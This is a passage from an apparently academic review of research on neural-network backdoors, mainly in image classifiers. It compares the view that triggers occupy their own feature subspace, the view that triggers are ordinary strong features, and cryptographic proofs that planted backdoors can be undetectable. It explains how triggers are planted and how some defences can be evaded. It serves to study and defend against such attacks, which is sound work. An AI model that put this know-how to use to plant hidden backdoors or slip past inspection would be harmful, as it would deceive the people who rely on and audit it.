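Their Proposition G.6 applies the decomposition above to the feature vector of each region $j$ of an image $x$. The output layer is linear, and its training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Let $w_c^{\text{det}}$ be the weights that class $c$ would have after ordinary training, and $w_c^\star$ its weights at a stationary point of the backdoored training, where the forces on the weights balance. The proposition states that

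$$w_c^\star = w_c^{\text{det}} + \Delta_c, \qquad \Delta_c \in \operatorname{span}\{t_j(x)\}.$$

The backdoor changes the output weights only within the trigger subspace. According to the proposition, the average score of each class on clean objects therefore stays the same, and clean predictions are "preserved to first order".

The proof starts from the fact that the ordinary loss has zero gradient at $w_c^{\text{det}}$. At $w_c^\star$, the gradients from the ordinary loss and the attack must cancel. The rest of the proof has three steps, all of which have gaps. The first is that the attack's gradient lies along $t$. The second is that the weights have therefore moved only along $t$. The third is that this movement leaves the average clean scores unchanged, because clean and trigger features are assumed to be uncorrelated.

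The gradient of a class score $w \cdot h$ with respect to $w$ is $h$, the whole feature vector. Dunnett and colleagues use this fact themselves in Proposition G.1, where the attack lowers the true class's score on triggered objects at a rate proportional to $\|h\|^2$. In Proposition G.6 they keep only $t$, on the grounds that the attack acts only on triggered objects. But a stop sign with a sticker still has the features of a stop sign. In network A, a small push of size 0.1 against the class "stop" has these effects:

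| | Weights for "stop" | "Stop" score, clean | "Stop" score, with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Push along $t$, as in G.6 | (1, 0, −0.2) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Push along $h$, as in G.1 | (0.7, −0.1, −0.2) | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With the full gradient, the score of the triggered sign falls by 1.4, and 1.0 of that fall also affects the clean sign.

The second gap is in the step from forces to weights. The ordinary loss resists changes to the weights only along directions in which clean features have some component. If separation is perfect, the loss does not resist the attack's push along $t$, so the stationary point in the proposition does not exist. If separation is imperfect, the resistance can be stronger in some directions than in others, so the weights need not move along $t$ even if the attack pushes them that way.

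The third gap is the assumption that the trigger's contribution is uncorrelated with the clean features. The proof relies on this assumption, but the proposition omits it, and only a later theorem, which also covers tolerance of the trigger's position and size, states it explicitly. Taken literally, it is also the wrong condition. Suppose the sticker adds (0, 1, 2) to every sign. A constant has zero correlation with anything, so the assumption holds, but moving the weights along (0, 1, 2) changes the score of a clean stop sign with the vector (3, 1, 0). The conclusion requires $t$ to be at right angles to the average clean feature vector, but requiring that assumes a form of separation, which is the point at issue. The literal assumption can also fail. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues whose trigger moved every digit up by one, the trigger's contribution had to vary with the digit,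 so it can hardly have been uncorrelated with the clean features.

Flynn and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theory of linear classifiers, but with better reason. Their trigger is a fixed direction in the input, and in a space with many dimensions an arbitrary direction is nearly at right angles to the class difference. This argument doesn't apply to the assumption Dunnett and colleagues make, because it is about learned features, which are not arbitrary directions. Flynn and colleagues also keep the small remaining overlap in their formulas, so a reader can see which terms disappear when it is zero.

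The conclusion of Proposition G.6 is more plausible than its proof. Suppose that the features are fixed and the trigger's component is entirely separate. The attack's push changes the clean scores at first, but ordinary training counteracts that change. Nothing counteracts the growth of the weight along $t$, which continues until triggered objects no longer score highly for their true class. The push then fades, and the clean scores end up close to where they began. An output layer can therefore acquire a backdoor with almost no effect on clean predictions if the features are already separate, as in network A. But the argument gives no reason to expect separate features, and the actual attack retrains the network, so the features are not fixed.

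Clean performance is the one consequence of the proposition that Dunnett and colleagues did measure. On COCO, mAP on clean images was:

| Object detector | Honest | Disappearance attack | Misclassification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| FCOS | 39.2 | 38.0 | 38.2 |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.4 | 44.7 |

Two of the networks lost about one mAP point, which fits the proposition fairly well. DINO, a transformer-based object detector, lost about six, and it is hard to call that preserved performance. These scores are weak evidence either way, because mAP also depends on where the network draws its boxes, which the proposition does not cover, and some of the loss may come from the retraining rather than the backdoor.

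### Clusters in the training data

Better evidence comes from studies that looked at features directly. The earliest are from 2018, and they examined poisoned training sets.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. They trained a network on poisoned data and recorded the last hidden layer's feature vector for every training example. They then grouped the vectors by label, compressed them to ten dimensions, and split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

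The algorithm always produces two clusters, whether or not a class contains poison. In clean classes, the clusters were often of similar size, and the most uneven split was 70% to 30%. In digit classes where 15% of the examples were altered, one cluster held about 15% of the examples, and the altered examples almost always fell into a different cluster from the clean ones. On MNIST with 10% poison, clustering the feature vectors separated altered from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so the difference was much clearer in the network's feature vectors than in the images. On traffic signs, clustering the feature vectors gave 100% accuracy.

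In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used variance instead of clusters. For each label, they subtracted the mean feature vector of its examples and found the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most. They scored each example by its squared distance from the mean along $v$, removed the examples with the highest scores, and retrained the network.

This works when the altered examples stretch the cloud of feature vectors. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples has a mean that differs from the mean of the rest by $\Delta$, this difference adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues prove that when the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a threshold along $v$ separates the groups almost completely if

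$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The condition requires the means to be at least 7.7 standard deviations apart for $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and 24.5 for $\varepsilon = 1\%$. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with smaller gaps.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added altered pictures of planes to the class "bird". The largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In each of the eight attacks they tabulate with 500 altered images, their method left at most seven of these images in the training set. After retraining, the attack success rate was within 0.6 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The signal was too weak in raw pixels. Their explanation is that the trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training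 amplifies it.

These results show that the trigger does not simply make an image's feature vector look like that of a typical member of the target class. They are weaker evidence for a trigger subspace, because the altered examples differ from the rest of their class in two ways. They carry the trigger, and they also show a different kind of object. In network A, a stop sign with a sticker and a clean speed-limit sign differ by

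$$(3, 1, 2) - (1, 3, 0) = (2, -2, 2).$$

Two thirds of the squared length of this difference comes from the first two features, which are unrelated to the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explain their result mainly in this way, arguing that altered examples largely resemble their original class. Their plots show the altered digits close to clean digits of that class. Mislabelled images with no trigger might also form a cluster, but neither paper tests this.

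The tables of Tran and colleagues suggest that the trigger does play a part. In the main runs with 250 altered images, their method missed more of these images when the backdoor was weaker:

| Attack success rate before removal | Altered images left |
|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 |
| 83.3% | 24 |
| 88.8% | 10 |
| 89.8% | 7 |
| 97.9% or more (four runs) | 0 |

Every run had the same number of mislabelled images. If these images stood out only because of their original class, a weak trigger should not have made them harder to find. But the runs also differed in their source and target classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of trigger strength.

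Later work found limits to these methods. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey, reports that altered and clean examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. This fits Tran and colleagues' finding that 250 altered images were not enough to fully implant two single-pixel backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to triggers that happen to work in unpoisoned networks. Classes containing images with these triggers split into two clusters no more clearly than clean classes did. A defender of the subspace view would expect this, because training on clean data does not push a network to develop separate features for a trigger. Still, the result shows that a trigger can work without producing a visible cluster.

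### Triggered images on a hyperplane

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, state the view in geometric terms. A trigger works whatever else the image shows. They infer that the features representing the trigger are orthogonal to the other features, and that triggered images lie on a hyperplane in feature space. By this they mean the set

$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\},$$

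where $a$ is a feature vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $m$ is now a mask that selects certain neurons. The selected neurons have fixed values on $H$, and all others can vary. In network A, every triggered sign has 2 as its third feature, so all triggered signs lie on one plane. With more than one selected neuron, $H$ has fewer dimensions than a hyperplane in the strict sense.

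In general, we cannot infer from a trigger's behaviour that it has a subspace of its own. In network B, the sticker also works on any sign whose lead for "stop" is less than 4, even though it uses the same feature as the class "speed limit".

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six different attacks and plotted the features of the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. The first two axes are the main directions of variation among clean images. The third is the overall size of the activations in the top 3% of neurons, ranked by their importance to the backdoor. Most triggered images had similar values on the third axis, unlike clean images.

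This is some evidence of constancy, because the selected neurons respond with similar strength to many different triggered images. It is poor evidence of separation, because Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for their role in the backdoor, so triggered images were bound to stand out on that axis. They also drew the three axes at right angles, so the plot doesn't show the angle between trigger features and class features inside the network.

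Wang and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by turning the idea into a screening method called FeatureRE. It searches for a small set of features that, when fixed at certain values, cause the network to assign clean images from other classes to the target class. In their comparison with other methods of this kind, FeatureRE distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones with an average accuracy of 93%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 86.5% when they searched at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% at the last. Backdoored networks thus usually have a small group of features that can control the prediction, while clean networks seldom do, at least within the limits they set on the search. But the search does not establish whether clean images of the target class use the same features.

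Wang and colleagues go further and claim that any successful backdoor leads to orthogonal features in the last convolutional layer. When they trained networks to avoid this separation, attack success fell from 99.98% to 93.67% and clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%. They read these losses as support for their claim, but the result counts against it, because a backdoor that works on more than nine in ten triggered images is still successful.

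Other work uses "orthogonality" differently. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, scored 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 to find out why existing defences often fail on some of them. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), orthogonality in this line of work is between gradients, meaning that the weight changes that would improve the backdoor are at right angles to those that would improve ordinary classification. This helps explain how a network can learn both tasks at once. The tasks may still share features, because a gradient depends on the network's errors as well as its features.

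### Moving features along the trigger direction

A more direct test is to change the feature vector and see what happens to the prediction. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated the trigger direction by averaging the feature vectors of correctly classified clean images, averaging those of the same images with the trigger, and subtracting:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}.$$

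They used the 512 features just before the output layer of ResNet-18. This calculation requires knowing the trigger, so it can be used to study a known backdoor but not to find an unknown one. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), which takes the same kind of average in a different architecture, states this limitation explicitly.

Abad, Franch and colleagues took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved their feature vectors step by step along $d$, without adding the trigger to the images. At the start, the mean probability of the target class was about 7%. It reached about 90% at 0.6 of the full displacement and nearly 100% at the full displacement. The images varied widely between 0.3 and 0.7, but by the end all of them had a high target probability. (The printed formula omits the length of the displacement, but the text makes clear that 1 stands for the full distance to the triggered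 features.)

Unlike the clusters and the hyperplane plot, this experiment is an intervention. It shows that shifting the features along one average direction is enough to produce the planted behaviour, at least for one network and a small white patch. It does not show that only the trigger uses that direction. In both of the small networks, shifting a clean stop sign's features by a fraction $\alpha$ of the full displacement gives a "speed limit" score of $1 + 4\alpha$ and leaves the "stop" score at 3. The softmax probability of "speed limit" therefore rises from 12% at $\alpha = 0$ to 60% at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 88% at $\alpha = 1$, whether the sticker has a feature to itself or uses the one for speed-limit signs. A useful control would be to move the features the same distance towards the average clean image of the target class, but Abad, Franch and colleagues do not report one.

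The opposite intervention is to subtract the average shift from the features of a triggered image. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested this on seven attacks, using CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They estimated the shift at each of five layers from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, then measured how often the network gave the true class after the subtraction. In every configuration, at least one layer gave strong recovery. In more than half, accuracy on the repaired images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy. The worst result was 84.1%, against a clean accuracy of 97.5%, for an attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

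These results are the best evidence for constancy. If $t$ varied greatly between images, subtracting its average would seldom restore the right class. The results also show that information about the original object survives alongside the trigger. But constancy depends on the layer. For an attack that slightly warps the whole image, subtraction worked best at the third of the five layers and poorly at the first two. Ahlers and colleagues found that the best layer depended mainly on the attack and was much the same across datasets and architectures. They suggest that simple patterns produce a consistent shift early in the network and more complex ones only later. Any claim that the trigger has a direction should therefore specify the layer. Subtraction also doesn't test separation, because it works just as well in network B, where subtracting (0, 4, 0) from (3, 5, 0) gives back the clean stop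 sign.

Abad, Franch and colleagues make one claim that would bear on separation. They describe the feature vectors of clean images as a cloud that is thin along $d$, meaning that clean images hardly vary along the trigger direction, and they say the trigger shifts the whole cloud in that direction. However, they do not report how thin the cloud is, and they leave the target class out of it. If the trigger uses the features of the target class, images of that class are the most likely to extend along $d$.

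## The view that a trigger is an ordinary strong feature

The evidence for a trigger subspace comes from comparing triggered images with clean ones, without comparing triggers with other features a network learns from few examples. Images of a rare dog breed might also form their own cluster or have their own direction in feature space. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is another feature of this kind, and that nobody can distinguish it from the others without assumptions about the data or the attack.

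### Cats in hats

Methods that treat altered examples as outliers draw on robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known distribution and an attacker chooses the rest. The guarantees depend on knowing something about that distribution, for example that it is roughly Gaussian. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that we have almost no formal description of this kind for photographs.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Each altered picture is still correctly labelled, and an untampered dataset could contain many pictures of cats in hats by chance. A procedure that takes only the dataset as input must therefore return the same result whether the hats were added deliberately or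 were there by chance.

This reasoning holds only for datasets that could have arisen without tampering. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, stop signs with stickers had the label "speed limit", an error that a person checking the data could see. The argument is also about what can be inferred from the data, so it does not settle how a network represents the trigger. It is compatible even with network A in the previous section, which had a separate internal feature for the sticker, as long as networks can also have separate internal features for rare natural patterns.

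Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every screening method depends on an assumption, stated or not. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, for example, rely on altered and clean examples separating in feature space, while other methods rely on the trigger being small.

### How strong is a feature?

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears. To measure its strength, they consider many networks trained on random subsets of the data. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on images with the feature when the subset contains exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The margin is the score of the image's labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. For altered images with false labels, a high margin therefore means that the attack works.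 The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

A network gets considerably better at recognizing a rare dog breed from one more training picture of it, but changes very little from one more picture that contains sky.

Khaddaj and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature. First, the margin on triggered images is low without altered examples and high with all of them, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. This shows that the trigger is strong at some point, but not that it is the strongest feature. Second, if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to design a screening method that favors the planted one. This second reason is reasonable if the goal is a safe network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether anyone tampered with the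 data.

Nobody can list all the features in a dataset and measure each one, so Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximation called a datamodel. For an image $z$, it gives every training example $i$ a weight $w_{z,i}$, and the predicted margin on $z$ is the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset. In subsets of a fixed size, one more example with the feature means one fewer without it. The strength is therefore approximately

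$$s \approx \operatorname{mean}_{z}\left(\bar{w}_{z,\text{with}} - \bar{w}_{z,\text{without}}\right),$$

where $z$ runs over the images with the feature, and the two terms are the average weights of training examples with and without it. To find the strongest feature, one looks for the group of training images that most raise each other's margins. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search would return precisely the altered examples if the trigger is stronger than any other feature by a sufficient amount and the datamodels are accurate enough. An exact search takes too long, so they run an approximate one 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, and give high scores to images that often end up in the groups it finds.

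### What the procedure achieved

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. Four attacks gave the altered images false labels, and four altered only images that already belonged to the target class. They removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores (20% in one experiment), trained a new network on the rest, and compared the result with other methods. The ranges below are in per cent, except for the last column, which is in percentage points:

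| Method | Attack success, false labels | Attack success, correct labels | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5–99.2 | 15.7–58.6 | – |
| Activation clustering | 51.3–99.0 | 5.4–45.4 | −0.1 to 1.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 10.4–95.9 | 0.7–24.7 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 0.6–0.8 | 0.7–26.1 | 0.1–0.9 |
| Strongest feature | 0.8–2.3 | 0.8–3.6 | 1.6–3.3 |

Activation clustering had separated altered digits almost perfectly on MNIST, but here it had practically no effect on the attacks with false labels. This supports the claim that the assumption of separation in feature space can fail. The case for the strongest-feature assumption is less clear. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes instead that altered examples do not help a network classify clean ones, did about as well as the strongest-feature defense on six of the eight attacks and reduced accuracy less,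 though it was clearly worse on the other two. The strongest-feature defense reduces accuracy more partly because it removes so much data. When the attacker had altered 1.5% of the images, at least 85% of the images it removed were clean.

The assumption failed in one experiment, where the attacker had altered 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. A random half of the set contained about 1,250 of them, which was enough for the networks to learn the trigger. One more altered image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. In random pairs of one altered and one clean image, the altered image ranked higher only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Training on 30% of the set instead of half raised this to 99%. A trigger can therefore appear weak on this measure because the networks have learned it so well. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by using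 their knowledge of which images were altered, which a defender would not have.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The view also implies that a network can have triggers even if no attacker planted them. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, gives an example from aerial photography. Schools often have a playing field next to them and military bases seldom do, so a network may learn to treat a playing field as a sign of a school. If a base has a soccer field, the network may classify it as a school, and someone could build a field to cause that mistake. The field then works like a trigger whose target class is "school".

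Khaddaj and colleagues give two examples from real networks. A small tennis ball can make an ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and antlers push a CIFAR-10 network towards "deer". These are less convincing as shortcuts, because the tennis ball really is in the picture and antlers are a good sign of a deer.

Researchers disagree about whether to call such cues backdoors. In the Gaussian model of Seddik and Seddik, a trigger that points partly towards the target class causes misclassifications even in a neuron trained on clean data. In the earlier example with $S = 1.5$ and $A = 5$, if the cosine between the trigger and the class difference is −0.5 after correction for the spread, the clean neuron assigns $\Phi(-1.5 + 2.5)$, or 84%, of triggered source examples to the target class, compared with 7% for an unrelated trigger. Seddik and Seddik write that this "is not a backdoor", but *Backdoor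 Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* defines a backdoor by what the network does, whatever the cause. This part of the dispute is about terminology, but several studies have tried to determine whether unplanted triggers work as well as planted ones.

### Searching clean networks for triggers

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* examined 56 normally trained networks from public sources, 40 of them for images, and found 315 trigger-like patterns. Every network had at least one. In a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the answer to one particular class on 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. For 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average success rates were:

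| Change to the image | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Half of the picture replaced with another picture | 99.95 |
| Small patch | 88.3 |
| Faint pattern blended over the whole picture | 86.4 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 |
| Slight warping | 31.5 |

These figures use each network's best result among the five or six target classes tried, so they overstate the result for a typical class. The first row is weak evidence for the view, since "airplane" is a reasonable label for a picture that is half airplane. The last row is evidence against the broadest form of the view. The paper concludes that warping triggers have no natural counterpart, so a network that responds reliably to warping probably did not learn to do so from ordinary photographs.

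The patterns seem to come mainly from the data. In the paper, most of the patterns constructed on three CIFAR-10 networks still worked on more than 70% of images when tried on networks with different architectures. One would expect this if the networks had learned the same features from the same pictures. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) also reports trigger-like patterns in clean networks, with success rates of 81.4% for handwritten digits, 73.7% for traffic signs and 90.5% for faces.

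Reese and colleagues found weaker patterns. They took clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI and searched each for a patch that would make it misread signs consistently. In the backdoored networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases set aside, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. No small patch on the sign itself succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack".

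The difference from the earlier results may be due to the task. The patches had to work on signs in varied scenes, under simulated rain and fog, and many of the networks had been adversarially trained. The programme also designed its planted triggers to be reliable, so the comparison does not cover weak backdoors. The gap in success rate supports the assumption that a trigger is the strongest feature, and it gives defenders something to look for. But it is a difference of degree, and does not show that networks process planted triggers differently from other features.

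All three studies used the network's own responses to search for their patterns, so the patterns need not look like anything in a photograph. When Reese and colleagues replaced the contents of their patches with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign, the patches worked much less well. The results show that clean networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but are only indirect evidence that ordinary objects act as triggers.

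### Everyday objects as planted triggers

Physical objects other than the reading glasses used by Chen and colleagues can also serve as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven objects on three face-recognition networks, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Most of the objects worked, but earrings did not.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) used existing photographs. ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection, already contain many pictures in which an everyday object, such as a pair of jeans, appears next to other things. The researchers changed only the labels of such pictures, and networks trained on them behaved like networks with a deliberately photographed trigger. Because the new labels were false, however, the experiment does not reproduce the case of the cats in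 hats, where the labels were correct.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, searched a backdoored network for triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Their method's first five guesses included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search. A search can therefore find an ordinary object if the investigator assumes the trigger is something a person could wear. This agrees with Khaddaj and colleagues, who claim only that a search cannot succeed without assumptions.

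### Traces in the frequencies

Most triggers in the literature are digital edits, which can differ measurably from natural content. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, broke images down into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In natural photographs, the contribution of a frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. Images with digital triggers had much more high-frequency content. A pasted square has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures weakens the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels.

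Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell clean images from images with random edits, such as coloured blocks or noise, and tested it on triggers it had never seen. It flagged 98.5% of triggered images on average. For the white-square trigger from *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% when it used frequencies but only 1.4% when it used pixels. This is a serious objection to the claim that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features, since the classifier worked without information about the attack or the network.

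The classifier did need to learn what clean images look like. The published accuracies imply that, when trained and tested on the same dataset, it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and about 12% on German traffic signs. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the traffic signs, it wrongly flagged about 63%. So what counts as unnatural depends heavily on the dataset, and Khaddaj and colleagues can reply that the classifier works because it assumes something about the natural distribution.

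Zeng and colleagues themselves attribute the traces to how a digital pattern looks or how someone added it to the image, and they also found that digital triggers need not leave such traces. Wenger and colleagues stress that a physical trigger is already in the scene when someone takes the photograph. The camera records a sticker or a pair of glasses in the same way as everything else, so there is no editing to detect. A brightly patterned object may still add high frequencies, but the lettering on a sign does too. Zeng and colleagues tested only digital triggers, so their figures cannot be applied to real objects. The spectrum of an image also provides no information about the features that the network computes from it.

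### What the view predicts about false alarms

If planted triggers and natural shortcuts differ only in strength, a screening method that looks for patterns that control the prediction should sometimes flag clean networks. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss weaker backdoors. The rate of false alarms should also vary with the training dataset, because shortcuts come from the data.

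The TrojAI results only partly fit this view. Reese and colleagues counted the clean networks that at least half of the competing teams misjudged with their best methods. In nine of twelve rounds, which covered several kinds of network, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks, and in the other three at most 3%. In one round with text classifiers, half of the misjudged networks had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. Shortcuts in that dataset could be the reason, but Reese and colleagues note that the screening methods may just have worked poorly on unfamiliar data. The misjudged networks also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which the view does not obviously predict.

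Reese and colleagues did not establish that the misjudged networks contained natural triggers, and their patch experiments led them to doubt that such triggers had distorted the programme's results. In their executive summary, they write less cautiously, describing natural triggers as "blurring the line" between flawed and attacked networks. As a more direct test, they propose scoring many clean networks by how strongly each relies on shortcuts and checking whether screening methods flag the high-scoring ones more often. So far they have computed such scores for only one network, which classifies satellite images.

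## The view that a backdoor need leave no detectable trace

Screening methods rely on some sign of the planted behaviour, such as a cluster of altered examples or an unusually strong feature. On the third view, these signs are by-products of particular attacks, and an attacker who controls training could avoid them. Cryptographers have proved versions of this claim, but for a narrower range of networks than the general claim covers.

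### What "undetectable" means

The work began with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which compares two training procedures. The honest procedure returns a network $h$, while the malicious one returns a network $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can change the output of $\tilde h$ on any input by altering that input slightly. This alteration is the trigger, and it may differ from one image to the next.

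An inspector receives a network and must work out which procedure produced it. Let $A$ be any inspection procedure that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 otherwise. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every $A$ that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. "Reasonable" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter $n$, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$. As in encryption, a larger $n$ makes the secret harder to find.

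In the black-box version of the definition, the inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers. In the white-box version, the inspector also sees every weight. A clean test is a black-box inspection, so an undetectable backdoor must pass it. Otherwise, a noticeable difference in clean accuracy would be enough to tell the two procedures apart.

The definition concerns what an inspector can find, which may be less than what the network contains. A trigger that changes the prediction must change the class scores, and someone with the key could add the trigger to an image and see the feature vector change. The cryptographic view is therefore compatible with the other two. A trigger could have its own subspace, or be a feature like any other, and still be impossible to find without the key.

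### Which networks the theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues prove three main results:

| Inspector sees | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any network, however trained | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | The planted clique problem is hard |

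A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. Lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points with many dimensions, are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that these problems are hard, but an efficient method for solving the lattice problems would also break encryption schemes that many experts have studied.

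The black-box result applies to all models, including convolutional networks. It partly extends to inspectors who can read the weights. They still can't find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ, but they may well see that someone has added something to the network. In the setting of *BadNets*, where the user receives the weights and knows the intended architecture, seeing the addition could be enough to reject the network.

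The white-box results rule this out, but only for very simple networks. The first-layer weights in these networks are random, and training changes only the output layer. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the source of randomness. A user who demands proof of the training algorithm and data must therefore also check where the random numbers came from.

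In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box results to a wider class of networks. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their setting requires even the honest networks to contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs rewritten to hide how they work. Ordinary image networks don't contain such circuits.

The 2026 paper proves a stronger form of undetectability, in which no inspection procedure succeeds even with unlimited computing power. If honest and malicious training produce almost the same distribution of weights, then nearly every honest network must also have triggers that work as well as a planted one, and the attacker differs from everyone else only in knowing one. The word "planted" then describes only the attacker's knowledge. This is close to the position of Khaddaj and colleagues that triggers and natural features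 are the same kind of thing.

### A game about one suspicious input

Even if nobody can tell whether a network has a backdoor, a defender might still recognise the trigger when it appears in an input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender who both know a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output yes or no.

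1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must say which.

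The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$ could make the original function behave abnormally at $x^*$ and the "backdoored" one behave normally. No defence could then tell the two cases apart.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about $\max(1/2,\ 1 - c\,\varepsilon\,d)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ and $c$ is a constant. The defender therefore almost always wins when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The defender labels a sample of inputs with the function they received, learns a new function from the sample, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. A small enough sample will probably miss the rare inputs on which $f^*$ is wrong, so the new function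 reproduces only the honest behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

For a VC dimension of 100 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000, the proof uses samples of about 20,000 inputs and guarantees a win probability of about 98.5%, given enough repetitions. A large image network can have ten million weights, and its VC dimension is probably at least about that large. The same guarantee would require a backdoor that affects no more than one input in ten billion, and samples of two billion images each. The game also differs from the attacks described so far because its trigger is one particular input from the usual distribution, whereas a sticker works on many images and seldom appears in clean data.

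This defence generally takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that it becomes fast if some fast algorithm can learn the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ from examples. But no fast defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. In the proof, $f$ and $f^*$ differ on a single input out of $2^n$. A fast defender can do hardly better than guess at random, even when given the trigger, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

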